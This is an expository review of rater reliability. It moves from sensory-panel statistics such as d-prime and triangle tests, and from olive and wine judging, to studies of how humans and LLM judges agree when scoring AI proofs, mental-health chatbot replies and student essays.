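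D-prime assumes that a beer doesn't taste equally bitter at every sip. The sensations vary around an average, and in the standard model they follow a bell curve. D-prime is the distance between the averages of two beers, measured in standard deviations of that variation. If it is 0, nobody can tell the beers apart. If it is 1, the less bitter beer will still quite often seem more bitter.

For a two-way forced choice, d-prime is √2 × z(share correct), where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. A panelist who is right 70 percent of the time has a z of 0.524 and a d-prime of about 0.74.

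Sometimes a panelist gets one sample at a time and has to say whether it contains the extra bittering agent. The hit rate is how often the panelist says yes when the agent is there, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say yes when it isn't. For this task, d-prime is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). With 60 percent hits and 30 percent false alarms, it is 0.253 − (−0.524), or about 0.78, so this panelist is about as sensitive as the one who got 70 percent right in the forced choice.

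The false alarms matter because some people say yes more readily than others. *Thurstonian scaling for sensory discrimination methods*, by Bi and Kuesten, gives an example in which the hit rate is 90 percent but the false-alarm rate is 61 percent, so d-prime is only 1.00. Similarly, a rater who calls nearly every argument flawed will catch most of the real flaws, so the hit rate alone is a poor measure of how well a rater can spot them.

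### Why it helps to name the attribute

A triangle test asks people to pick the odd one out of three samples, while a three-way forced choice asks them to pick the one strongest in a named attribute. Guessing succeeds one time in three in both, but people do much better when the question names the attribute. In Bi and Kuesten's examples, the same difference between samples, a d-prime of about 1, corresponds to 64 percent correct in the forced choice but only 42 percent in the triangle test. In 60 trials, that would be about 38 correct answers in the forced choice, far above the 27 needed for statistical significance, and about 25 in the triangle test, which falls short.

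The reason is that the two questions call for different strategies. Suppose two glasses hold the less bitter beer and one holds the more bitter beer. The less bitter beers happen to taste like a 3 and a 5 for bitterness, and the more bitter one like a 6. A panelist asked to pick the most bitter glass picks the 6 and is right. A panelist asked to find the odd one out sees that the 5 and the 6 are closest together and wrongly picks the 3.

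Naming the attribute helps only if the samples differ in that attribute and the panelist knows what the word means. A panelist looking for bitterness may ignore a difference in smell that would have identified the odd sample in a triangle test. For raters of AI outputs, "Which of these two proofs has a step that doesn't follow?" should likewise be a more sensitive question than "Are these two proofs different in quality?", if the raters can recognize such a step.

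### Two panels under inspection

López-López, Sánchez-Gómez and colleagues (2019), in *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives*, checked a panel of 14 staff members at a Spanish food research institute. The panelists had long experience with table olives, though less with this style, and trained for about three months. They scored eight samples on 33 attributes in each of three sessions. The researchers added a session term to their statistical model to test whether the whole panel had become stricter or more lenient over time, and found no such change on any attribute.

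The panelists differed in severity on all 33 attributes. On 25 of them, they also differed significantly in how they ranked the olives or how much of the scale they used. The panel as a whole could tell the olives apart on 12 attributes. Some of the other 21, such as a soapy smell, were very faint or missing from the olives, so not all 21 are failures by the panel.

Three panelists stood out as weak. A11 found no significant difference between the olives on any attribute. A9 and A10 found one each, which is about what chance would produce over more than 30 tests. López-López and colleagues suggest training the three further, and removing them if that doesn't work.

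One kind of check isn't enough, as panelist A11 shows. A11 couldn't tell the olives apart but gave acceptably repeatable scores on all but one attribute, so a leader who relied only on hidden duplicates would have had little reason to worry.

López-López and colleagues list green skin, vinegar, bitterness and natural fruity or floral notes as the hard attributes. Green skin is an odd choice, because the panel discriminated best on it and the panelists agreed most closely about it, with a median correlation of 0.80 between each panelist's scores and the panel's. It may be listed because one panelist scored it much higher than everyone else. By agreement alone, the hardest attributes were residual mouthfeel, artificial fruity or floral notes, metallic flavor and rancidity, with median correlations between −0.22 and 0.06.

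The panelist who was best overall at telling the olives apart appeared to score residual mouthfeel in reverse, with a correlation of −0.86 with the panel. But the panel had no agreed order of the olives for that attribute, so there was little for this panelist to reverse.

Panelists sometimes differ in severity without disagreeing about how the samples compare. In *Development of Spirulina-Enriched Fruit and Vegetable Juices*, panelists differed in how high they scored most attributes, but there were no significant interactions. Because they differed mainly in severity, the leader could compare the juices without retraining anyone.

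In *Sensory variation of landrace peas (Pisum sativum L.)* by Westling, Leino and colleagues (2024), students with 20 hours of training scored six traditional Swedish pea varieties, three in each of two evaluations. The researchers excluded one student's scores because that student's repeatability was unsatisfactory in both evaluations. The remaining panelists, ten in the first evaluation and nine in the second, all had good repeatability.

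The panel could tell the peas apart on every attribute except spicy taste in the second evaluation (p = 0.325). Repeatability was rated poor for nutty taste in the first evaluation and for fermented odor in the second. "Poor" meant an error between the 90th and 95th percentiles, so the rating shows that these attributes were among the least repeatable, not that they missed a fixed standard.

The result for spicy taste may reflect the peas more than the panel. The spiciest varieties were in the first evaluation. In the second, the panel's error for spicy taste was half as large, as we would expect if most of the scores were close to zero. Assessors can easily repeat a score of zero for a taste that isn't there. A panel that scores honesty in a batch of entirely honest AI outputs could look very repeatable for the same reason.

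### When experts fail the check

Expert tasters don't always score the same wine consistently. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges was given 30 wines, three of them poured from the same bottle. Only about 10 percent of the judges kept their scores for those three glasses within a single medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked than about those they liked.

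A later paper, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009), proposed that a judge should need a weighted kappa of 0.7 to count as an expert. In each of two studies, fewer than 30 percent of the judges would have qualified. The 0.7 cut-off is a convention, like other cut-offs for kappa, but the medal results don't depend on it.

*Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) reports that correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 California State Fair were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, so the judges weren't scoring at random. Averaging over several judges would therefore give a more dependable ranking, though it wouldn't correct for habits they share. In 8,400 ratings from a system with medal thresholds at 80, 85 and 90 points, scores clustered just below the thresholds, which suggests that judges often chose a medal before choosing a number.

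The wine judges' poor results may come partly from the task. They tasted 30 wines in a flight, while the olive panel scored eight samples per session, and Bodington names palate fatigue and carryover from the previous wine as reasons a judge might score identical wines differently. The judges were also rating overall quality, which is partly a matter of preference, and no reference sample can set the standard for a gold medal. Giving an AI output a single quality score is more like the wine judges' task than the olive panel's.

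## Studies in which several people rate the same outputs

How well people agree about an AI system's output depends heavily on what they are judging. Mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a model reached the right answer, but they agree much less often on whether its logic is sound. Psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies to made-up messages from people in distress agreed poorly on all eight qualities they rated.

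### Mathematicians grading research-level proofs

For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected 77 problems from research mathematicians and had language models write proofs. The mathematician who wrote each problem graded the proofs of it from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution), without knowing which model had produced them. The grader also answered eight yes-or-no questions about each proof, four on errors and four on achievements.

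To check the grading, Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade the proofs for 18 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of judgments. The progress scores in a pair matched 56.2 percent of the time (kappa 0.40) and were within one point of each other 89.6 percent of the time. The second figure is high partly because the scale has only four scores. Two people who picked scores at random, using each score equally often, would be within one point of each other 62.5 percent of the time.

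Agreement on the yes-or-no questions varied widely:

| Question about the proof | Pairs in agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Does it show that the model understood the problem? | 81.5% |
| Is it useful? | 75.9% |
| Does it rely on made-up facts or theorems? | 74.4% |
| Does it misunderstand a concept? | 74.0% |
| Does it contain a mistake in calculation? | 70.4% |
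| Does it show insight? | 68.9% |
| Is any of the logic incorrect? | 66.7% |

Incorrect logic, the closest of the eight to a lack of rigor, has the lowest agreement, just below insight. These percentages include agreement by chance. The paper doesn't give the share of proofs that got each mark in this check, so kappa can only be estimated by assuming a share. If both graders found incorrect logic in half of the proofs, 66.7 percent agreement would mean a kappa of 0.33. If both found it in 30 percent, kappa would be 0.21. Under the same two assumptions, kappa for the correct end result would be 0.87 and 0.85, so the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is wider in kappa than in percentage agreement.

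The percentages also leave out every pair in which a grader answered "Not Sure" or "N/A". This probably makes the graders look more reliable than they are, since it removes some of the hardest cases. Each problem supplied eight pairs on average, so one badly matched grader could shift a percentage by several points.

When Schmitt and colleagues examined the disagreements, they found that the second grader sometimes marked a solution as incorrect because they didn't know that a result the model cited exists and applies. Flawed proofs in the benchmark often contain a single false claim, which the model may confidently present as a well-known result. Real theorems are introduced the same way, so a grader from a neighboring field may have trouble telling them from invented ones. The researchers expect fewer such mistakes in the benchmark itself, where the problem's author does the grading. That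 seems right, though an author grading alone has no second grader to catch any mistakes.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, on problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis, and collected a reply to each from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences.

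The ICC was highest for active listening, at 0.295. It was 0.204 for both correctness and empathy, 0.186 for harm severity and 0.161 for harm likelihood. It was lowest, at 0.087, for boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply conveys the limits of the model's role and advises professional help when the user needs it. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which means agreement was worse than chance.

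The three psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm, where one would most want consensus, than about most others. Their scores differed from the mean of the three by an average of 0.60 points for suicide and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues call this the widest disagreement in the study, but their figures also show a difference of 0.60 for replies to users with hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is small, at 0.14 points, though chance is unlikely to explain it (p = 0.022).

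The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and tended to give good scores to replies that couldn't. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, because a safe but cold reply may make a person close the chat and not try again. C put cultural context first and gave the lowest scores overall.

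The clearest disagreement was over boundaries. Rater C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

### Whether better measurement could help

Jafari and colleagues conclude that this disagreement is principled and that better calibration could not resolve it. The interviews partly support this. A and C have different views on what an AI should have to tell its users, and practice at scoring won't settle which of them is right.

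But the wording of the scale could account for much of the disagreement over boundaries. The rubric describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as a clear statement of the model's role, with a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply that never mentions being an AI, diagnoses nobody and suggests seeing a doctor partly fits both descriptions. C could give it a 2 for the missing disclaimer and A could give it a 4 for the referral, even if both read it the same way. If raters had been asked separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it oversteps, the two might have given nearly the same answers. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the researchers would have known that this was their only disagreement.

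Another weakness is that the study had only three psychiatrists, one for each philosophy. A may give high scores because of a safety-first outlook or because A is a lenient scorer, and the study would need several psychiatrists of each outlook to tell which. The researchers also chose the three to differ in specialty and theoretical orientation, so they may well disagree more than three psychiatrists picked at random. The interviews came after the scoring and asked why the ratings differed, which encourages psychiatrists to give a reason even for a score they entered by mistake.

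Jafari and colleagues appear to misread two of their own scales. They describe C as seeing the most harm in the replies because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78), but 5 is the safest score on both scales. Unless C used the scales backwards, C saw the least harm of the three raters, which doesn't fit the description of C as a psychiatrist who found the replies both dangerous and inadequate.

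The other two psychiatrists averaged 4.32 and 3.94 for severity, so all three considered the typical reply close to harmless. These averages also suggest that the replies differed little in harmfulness, which alone would lower the ICC.

The researchers argue that a larger pool of raters wouldn't help either. For the stability of the scores, it would. The standard formula for the ICC of an average over k raters is

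ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

By this formula, the average rating from 8 such psychiatrists would reach a reliability of 0.75 on active listening, which counts as excellent under the paper's convention. Reaching the same level on boundaries would take 32 psychiatrists. The better objection, which Jafari and colleagues also make, is that the average may represent a standard that no psychiatrist holds. If A insists on a score of 4 and C on a 2, a model trained on the average is trained toward a 3, which neither would defend.

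Elsewhere in the paper the researchers are more careful, calling the result an existence proof that needs replication and allowing that more calibration might address some of the differences. The study shows that three qualified people with an hour and a half of preparation can disagree badly on a vague scale, but not how much of the disagreement would remain with a clearer scale and the ten or more hours of training that tasting panels usually get.

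### Graders of undergraduate mathematics

People who mark first-year mathematics give the same score about as rarely as the psychiatrists did, so low exact agreement is not in itself a sign of clashing philosophies. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) collected two independent sets of marks for 65 solutions to first-year problems at Imperial College London. Three students had written the solutions, some with deliberate errors. On a scale from 0 to 5, the two marks were the same for 32.3 percent of the solutions, while any two of the psychiatrists gave the same score between 31.5 and 37.8 percent of the time. The mathematics marks were within one point of each other for 72.3 percent of the solutions, with a correlation of 0.49.

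Gohr and colleagues cite a small study by Moore in which four mathematics professors graded six proofs. The professors' marks differed more because they disagreed about how serious a mistake was than because some of them had assessed the proof wrongly. Graders could easily disagree in the same way under the marking scheme that Gohr and colleagues settled on for their language models. A solution that omits small logical steps gets a 4 and one with insufficient justification gets a 3, but many missing steps fit both descriptions.

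Raters can disagree often even when they use a detailed rubric. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers scored 171 calculus answers with the same rubric, which awards points criterion by criterion. They gave the same score about 45 percent of the time, and their scores often differed by more than one step on the scale. The researchers had picked these answers as a challenging set, so two people might agree more often on ordinary homework.

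Students wrote the answers in both studies, so the figures may not apply to AI outputs. A model's proof is easier to read than a student's handwritten one, but its mistakes may be harder to spot if they look like the confident false claims in IMProofBench.

### Tasks with high agreement

Raters agree much more when they only have to compare two things on the page. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Three raters judged whether the models' answers matched the conclusions of the reasoning traces before them. Their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) ranged from 0.81 to 0.88 across five datasets.

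Those three raters were LLM judges, so the result is only indirect evidence about people. The choice of items also helped raise kappa. In some of the tests, Zhao and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a misleading statement, which produced many answers that contradicted their traces. The judges therefore saw many mismatches as well as matches, and kappa can be high when both are common.

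*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) used an LLM judge to determine which answer a passage of reasoning supports. The judge's labels closely matched those of eight graduate students, with a micro-F1 score of 0.952, where 1 would be a perfect match. The judge also agreed with the students 93.8 percent of the time on whether a model had identified a flaw in earlier reasoning. Neither figure measures how well the students agreed with each other.

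Han and colleagues did measure agreement between the students on a different task. They had a language model write subtly flawed reasoning for thousands of problems, and two of the students checked each of 70 samples. A sample passed if the reasoning would lead a reader to one specific wrong answer, was otherwise coherent, and was subtle enough to fool a non-expert. The two students gave the same verdict on 85.5 percent of the samples.

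Whether that is good agreement depends on the statistic. Fleiss' kappa is 0.205, but the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa is 0.710, which Han and colleagues call substantial. With two possible verdicts, the adjusted kappa is twice the proportion of agreement, minus one, which assumes that chance agreement is 50 percent. Chance agreement was much higher than that because about 90 percent of the verdicts were "yes".

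Agreement varied by subject. Both students answered "yes" for every sample in law, paper reviews and questions about a given text, so their perfect agreement there doesn't show whether they would agree on which samples are bad. They agreed on only 7 of 10 samples in mathematics and 5 of 10 in code. Ten samples per subject is very few, but agreement was lowest in the two subjects where checking the reasoning takes the most technical work.

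The figures for people line up in a suspicious way when one adds the number of possible scores:

| Study | What people judged | Possible scores | Same score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gohr and colleagues | First-year mathematics | 6 | 32.3% |
| Jafari and colleagues | Mental health replies | 5 | 31.5–37.8% |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Progress on a research problem | 4 | 56.2% |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Incorrect logic | 2 | 66.7% |
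| Han and colleagues | Suitability of flawed reasoning | 2 | 85.5% |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Correct end result | 2 | 93.7% |

Raters pick the same score less often when they have more scores to choose from, even if they are all equally good. The first four rows therefore don't show that research mathematics is easier to grade than homework. The fairest comparison is between incorrect logic and the correct end result, because the same graders judged both on the same proofs with the same two options, so the difference in agreement must come mainly from the question.

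Agreement also depends on which model's outputs people rate. The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries were 0.92 points from their mean for GPT-5's replies and 0.76 points for Grok-4's. A developer who measures agreement on one model's outputs can't assume it will be the same for the next model's.

### Four sources of disagreement

Two raters can give the same output different scores because one made a careless mistake, one lacks relevant knowledge, they define the attribute differently, or they apply different standards. Any of these could lead two raters to disagree about the chatbot's argument that n² + n is always even because it is even for the first four numbers.

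| Source | How two raters could differ on the rigor of the chatbot's answer | What would end the disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | One skims the answer and takes the four checks for a proof | A second reading |
| Missing knowledge | One has never seen a pattern hold for many cases and then fail | A counterexample, such as n² + n + 41 |
| Unclear definition | One gives credit for rigor because the conclusion is true | An agreed definition, with examples |
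| Differing standards | Both see the gap, but one finds it forgivable in a reply to a student | A decision about how much such gaps should count |

The third column suggests a way to find the source of a disagreement. After the scoring, a researcher can ask the two raters to reread the output, give them any fact that one of them lacked, and then ask each to explain what the score stands for. If they still disagree, they probably have different standards. Gohr and colleagues came close to doing this. One of them reviewed every disagreement between the graders to settle on a final mark, but the paper doesn't report how many disagreements had each cause.

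Training raters to check an argument one step at a time can reduce slips somewhat. Averaging over more raters also helps.

Training raters in how to score does little when they lack relevant knowledge, such as whether an obscure theorem in algebraic geometry exists. It makes more sense to give the proof to a rater who works in that area, or to let raters look up what the model cites. Sometimes raters lack facts about the situation instead. Psychiatrist B pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving a reply, and that two raters may imagine different people. A few more details about the user in each message would have given all three raters the same person to imagine.

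Training should help most with unclear definitions, since tasting panels spend most of their training on these. The boundaries scale is one example, and Schmitt and colleagues provide another. Their website has a notes field where graders can write down their own rules, such as counting errors with matrices as calculation errors and errors of theory as errors of logic. These notes help each grader stay consistent, but two graders with different rules could spot the same mistake and still disagree on two of the eight questions. This may explain some of the low agreement on incorrect logic and calculation errors. If so, shared rules and a few worked examples would remove that part of the disagreement.

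Scores can also differ because the graders use different rubrics. Yu and colleagues describe a student who made errors in a derivative and found only one of two critical points. The teaching assistant gave 2 points and the LLM grader gave 5. The teaching assistant's rubric had only a few score levels, so the student's partial understanding received a low score, while the LLM grader's rubric gave points for each component. Yu and colleagues consider both scores defensible.

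Training can remove differences in standards from the scores, but only by getting raters to apply a standard someone else chose. This is often fine. For example, a developer can rule that a proof with an unproved main step gets at most a 2 for rigor, and more forgiving graders can learn to follow the rule. But Jafari and colleagues warn that long calibration sessions may produce conformity where there should be independent professional judgment. That is a real drawback when raters disagree about what an AI should tell a suicidal user. In such cases, reporting A's and C's scores separately is more informative than training one of them to score like the other.

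### The lack of repeat ratings

Slips should be the easiest of the four to measure, since raters only have to score some of the outputs twice. None of the four studies of people scoring mathematics or mental health replies reports doing this. Jafari and colleagues list this omission among their limitations. Yu and colleagues had two language models score each of the 171 calculus answers three times. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same score all three times for 77 percent of the answers and o3-mini for 73 percent, but they report no such figure for the two human reviewers. Four studies are too few to show how common repeat ratings are in the field.

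Without repeat ratings, one can't tell whether a low correlation between raters comes from carelessness or from settled differences of opinion. If slips are independent and both raters are equally repeatable, then

correlation between raters = correlation between their settled opinions × repeatability

where repeatability is the correlation between a rater's first and second scores. The graders in the study by Gohr and colleagues had a correlation of 0.49. If their repeatability was 0.95, their settled opinions correlate at 0.52, so nearly all of the disagreement is real. If it was 0.70, the settled opinions correlate at 0.70. And if it was only 0.49, the two graders hold identical opinions and all of the disagreement comes from slips. In the first case the graders need to talk about what the marks mean, whereas in the last they need shorter sessions or a second look at each solution.

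Psychiatrist C gave 92 percent of the replies a 2 for boundaries. Careless scoring would probably have been less uniform, which suggests that careless errors explain little of the gap between A and C on that factor.

### What agreement cannot show

Raters can agree and still be wrong. If both graders of a proof in IMProofBench had not known a theorem that the model cited, they would have judged a sound proof to be wrong, and the reliability check would have counted this as agreement.

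Agreement also does not show that raters could have found a flaw without help. The students who checked the flawed reasoning for Han and colleagues had an explanation of each flaw, so their 85.5 percent agreement rate measures how often two people gave the same verdict on a flaw already pointed out to them.

Agreement between people is also a poor standard for judging a model that grades. Gohr and colleagues had language models write feedback on the 65 solutions, and had other models turn the feedback into marks. With the best combination, these marks correlated with the final human marks at 0.57 or better, compared with 0.49 between the two human graders. This doesn't show that the model grades better than people do, because one of the researchers had settled the final marks by reviewing the graders' disagreements, which should have removed some of their errors. A model no better than either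 grader could therefore match the final marks more closely than the graders matched each other.

For the mental health replies, nobody had a correct answer to compare the scores with. Psychiatrist A said the profession predicts suicide risk with only 54 percent accuracy, and B remarked that there is no blood test for a good response. Even if the three raters had agreed on every score, they would only have shared a guess about how a user would fare over the following months, which no one could check because the users were imaginary.

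## Studies of whether raters score separate qualities or one overall impression

A rater who scores an answer separately for rigor, honesty and clarity may be making three judgments or recording one overall impression three times. Agreement between raters doesn't show which, because raters who all score their overall impression can agree very well. To find out, researchers correlate each rater's attribute scores, sometimes after removing the part that overall quality explains, or they change one attribute of an output and check whether the scores for the others change too.

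### Correlations between attribute scores

In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score reasoning traces from nine open models on four attributes, each from 1 to 5. Scores for faithfulness (no contradictions or hidden shortcuts), coherence (the steps follow from each other) and utility (each step helps, and its calculations are right) nearly always rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. Factuality (the trace sticks to the facts of the problem) correlated with these three at only 0.35 to 0.61.

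Correlations above 0.90 may reflect a halo effect, but a rater without one could produce them too. A model that goes wrong on a problem tends to write steps that contradict each other, don't follow from earlier steps and don't help solve the problem, so the trace is bad in all three ways. The definitions also overlap, since a wrong calculation counts against utility and usually breaks the chain of logic. Even with a perfect rater, correlations will be higher across traces that vary widely in quality than across similar traces.

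The judge in this study also saw the correct final answer, so it could have marked down all three attributes whenever a trace ended in the wrong number. This halo effect would produce the same correlations.

Low correlations between qualities are ambiguous too, because random scores are also uncorrelated. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), an LLM judge rated explanations of AI systems' predictions on eight qualities. Clarity, simplicity and interpretability were strongly correlated, while actionability was less correlated with the rest. The paper concludes that the qualities are related but distinct. That may be right, but actionability would also correlate weakly with the others if the judge didn't apply a consistent definition of it.

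### Correlations with overall quality removed

A better test starts with a statistical model that estimates the expected score from the quality of the output, the severity of the rater and how hard it is to score well on the attribute. The residual is the actual score minus the expected one.

Suppose two answers each have an expected score of 3 on rigor, honesty and clarity. A rater who gives the first answer 4 on all three and the second 2 on all three has residuals of +1 on every quality for the first and −1 for the second. This pattern suggests that the rater liked one answer and disliked the other. A rater without halo would have residuals that varied independently across the qualities, such as +1, 0 and −1 for one answer.

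In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used this test in an audit of LLM judges that grade student essays. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, on five competencies worth 200 points each. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from a 2012 competition. Two trained people had already scored each of these English essays. The judges scored every essay three times. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

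The judges' raw scores for the five competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79. Sunkavalli attributes most of this correlation to the students, since those who argue well often also write well. The residuals correlated at 0.26 on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the judge.

To find out whether that is a lot, Sunkavalli had planned to compare it with the trained people's scores on the English essays. Their residuals correlated at 0.15 on average, so the judges seemed to show more halo. But the comparison set Portuguese essays on one rubric against English essays on another. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 judges score two of the English sets on the same traits as the people, and the result reversed:

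| English essay set | Judges, median | Judges, range | The two trained people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained human raters, and considers the question unresolved. That caution seems right, because the human raters' results depended heavily on how the expected scores were calculated. Their residuals correlated at 0.00 to 0.26 when the expected scores came from human ratings alone, but at 0.36 to 0.59 when they came from human and LLM ratings together.

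A likely reason is that 11 of the 13 raters in the joint calculation were models, so the expected scores mostly reflected how the models scored each essay. If a person judged an essay differently, several of their residuals would have risen or fallen together, and this would have counted as halo. But the person may have been right, since someone who alone notices that an essay misreads its topic has good reason to lower more than one score. The reversed result may therefore make the model judges look better than they are.

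To test a remedy, Sunkavalli also had six of the cheaper judges score 125 essays using a separate call for each competency instead of one call for all five. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. About half of the shared impression therefore seems to come from scoring the competencies in the same call. The rest remains across separate calls, so it must come from something in the essay that the judge reacts to every time.

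The drop in correlations is a little surprising, because people in the tasting experiments who had only one scale used it to record other impressions too. The same behavior here would have raised the correlations. But lower correlations don't prove that the separate scores were more accurate.

### Severity and new versions of a judge

Differences in severity were a much larger problem than halo in the essay audit. On the 1,000-point Portuguese scale, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them on the same essays. Yet their scores correlated with the human scores almost equally well, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all 12 judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

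Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so a developer who picks a judge by its correlation with human scores learns nothing about its severity. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays and don't record who gave each score, so they are weak evidence of which judge scores at the right level, though the 219-point gap doesn't depend on them.

On the English essays, the two trained people differed in severity by about 1 percent of the score range, while the eleven judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent of it. Eleven raters will usually span a wider range than two, but the standard deviation, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times as large for the judges' averages as for the people's.

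With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then corrected the model's scores by their average gap from the human scores on 100 other essays. Wrongful fails dropped to 10 percent, but wrongful passes rose from 1 to 16 percent, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

A single correction isn't enough, partly because a judge may be harsher on some essays than on others. On two of the four English sets, all 11 judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth the pattern was reversed. The correction also may not work with a new rubric. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to severe barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English rubric changed it considerably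 (0.56).

Updating a model can also change its severity:

| Update | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' scores would fall sharply even if the essays were equally good. The direction of the change isn't predictable, since one Sonnet update made the judge more lenient and the next made it much harsher. These are all older models, so the numbers won't apply to current ones, but there is no obvious reason newer updates would avoid the problem.

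Agreement with people also changed in four of the five updates, although Sunkavalli had expected that monitoring agreement alone would miss such shifts. Rescoring a fixed set of essays is still the better check, because it shows the direction and size of the shift. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the 19-point shift took about 100. Rescoring requires access to the old version, or at least its scores, for comparison, and the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 midway through the study.

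Averaging several scores for each essay doesn't correct a judge's severity, because severity is a systematic error. By Sunkavalli's threshold of 0.80, nine of the 12 judges gave dependable scores after one reading, and the other three after two.

### Agreeing on attributes and disagreeing on the winner

If one overall impression determined all of a rater's scores, two raters who preferred different responses should also disagree about the responses' attributes. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgeProfile* with 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. They asked 21 LLM judges which response in each pair was better and, in separate calls, which had more of each of 87 attributes. They asked every attribute question twice, once with the responses in each order, and counted a verdict only if the judge picked the same response both times.

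Seven people also judged 23 of the pairs, including 21 on which the LLM judges had disagreed about the winner. On those 21 pairs, any two people chose the same winner 57.6 percent of the time but gave the same verdict on an attribute 92.8 percent of the time.

In one pair, both responses answered a question about which kind of stand mixer to buy. All seven people found response A more concise and response B more vivid, but three preferred A, three preferred B and one abstained. The people who preferred A therefore still recognized that B was more vivid. They had stated their overall preference first, which if anything should have encouraged a halo effect, where an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities.

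This is good evidence that people can separate attributes like vividness and concision. But both are matters of style, and raters who like an answer have little reason to overrate it on either. The halo effect should be stronger for attributes that everyone considers good, such as rigor or insight.

The LLM judges showed a similar pattern. In the main comparison of 19 judges, two that chose the same winner agreed on attributes 91.9 percent of the time, and two that chose different winners still agreed 85.9 percent of the time. Cao and colleagues left out two small models because those models picked whichever response came second about 80 percent of the time. Including them lowers agreement between judges that chose different winners to 83.6 percent.

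That average hides large differences between attributes. These are some of the figures for all 21 judges:

| Attribute | Agreement when judges chose the same winner | Agreement when they chose different winners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledgment of limitations | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| Uncertainty expression | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| Rigor | 91.8% | 82.3% |
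| Clarity | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| Logical validity | 89.6% | 67.7% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |
| Calibration | 87.9% | 62.4% |

Judges that chose different winners mostly agreed on attributes they could see on the page, such as length. They agreed much less on attributes that need checking, such as whether the facts are right. For example, they agreed on how much uncertainty a response expressed but often disagreed on calibration, which normally means whether the stated confidence is justified. Honesty depends on calibration. They also agreed more on rigor than on logical validity, even though an argument with invalid logic can't be rigorous. Perhaps they took rigor to mean that a response looked thorough.

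Clarity and hallucination rate are exceptions. Raters can judge clarity from the text alone, but agreement on it was only 70.1 percent. Agreement on hallucination rate was high, even though raters usually have to look up a fact to tell that it was invented.

The right-hand column also exaggerates the difference. Judges presumably tend to choose the response they believe is correct, so two judges that disagree about correctness will often choose different winners. Pairs with different winners therefore overrepresent disagreements about correctness. Across all pairs, the judges agreed on final-answer correctness 88.1 percent of the time, not far below the 93.2 percent for verbosity.

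A halo effect would produce the same pattern with cause and effect reversed. A judge that favors a response for its tone may then rate it correct. Separate calls don't rule this out, because the same model reads the same text and can form the same impression again. The drop from 91.9 to 66.0 percent therefore doesn't show whether judgments of correctness determine the winner or the judge's preference for a response leads it to rate that response correct.

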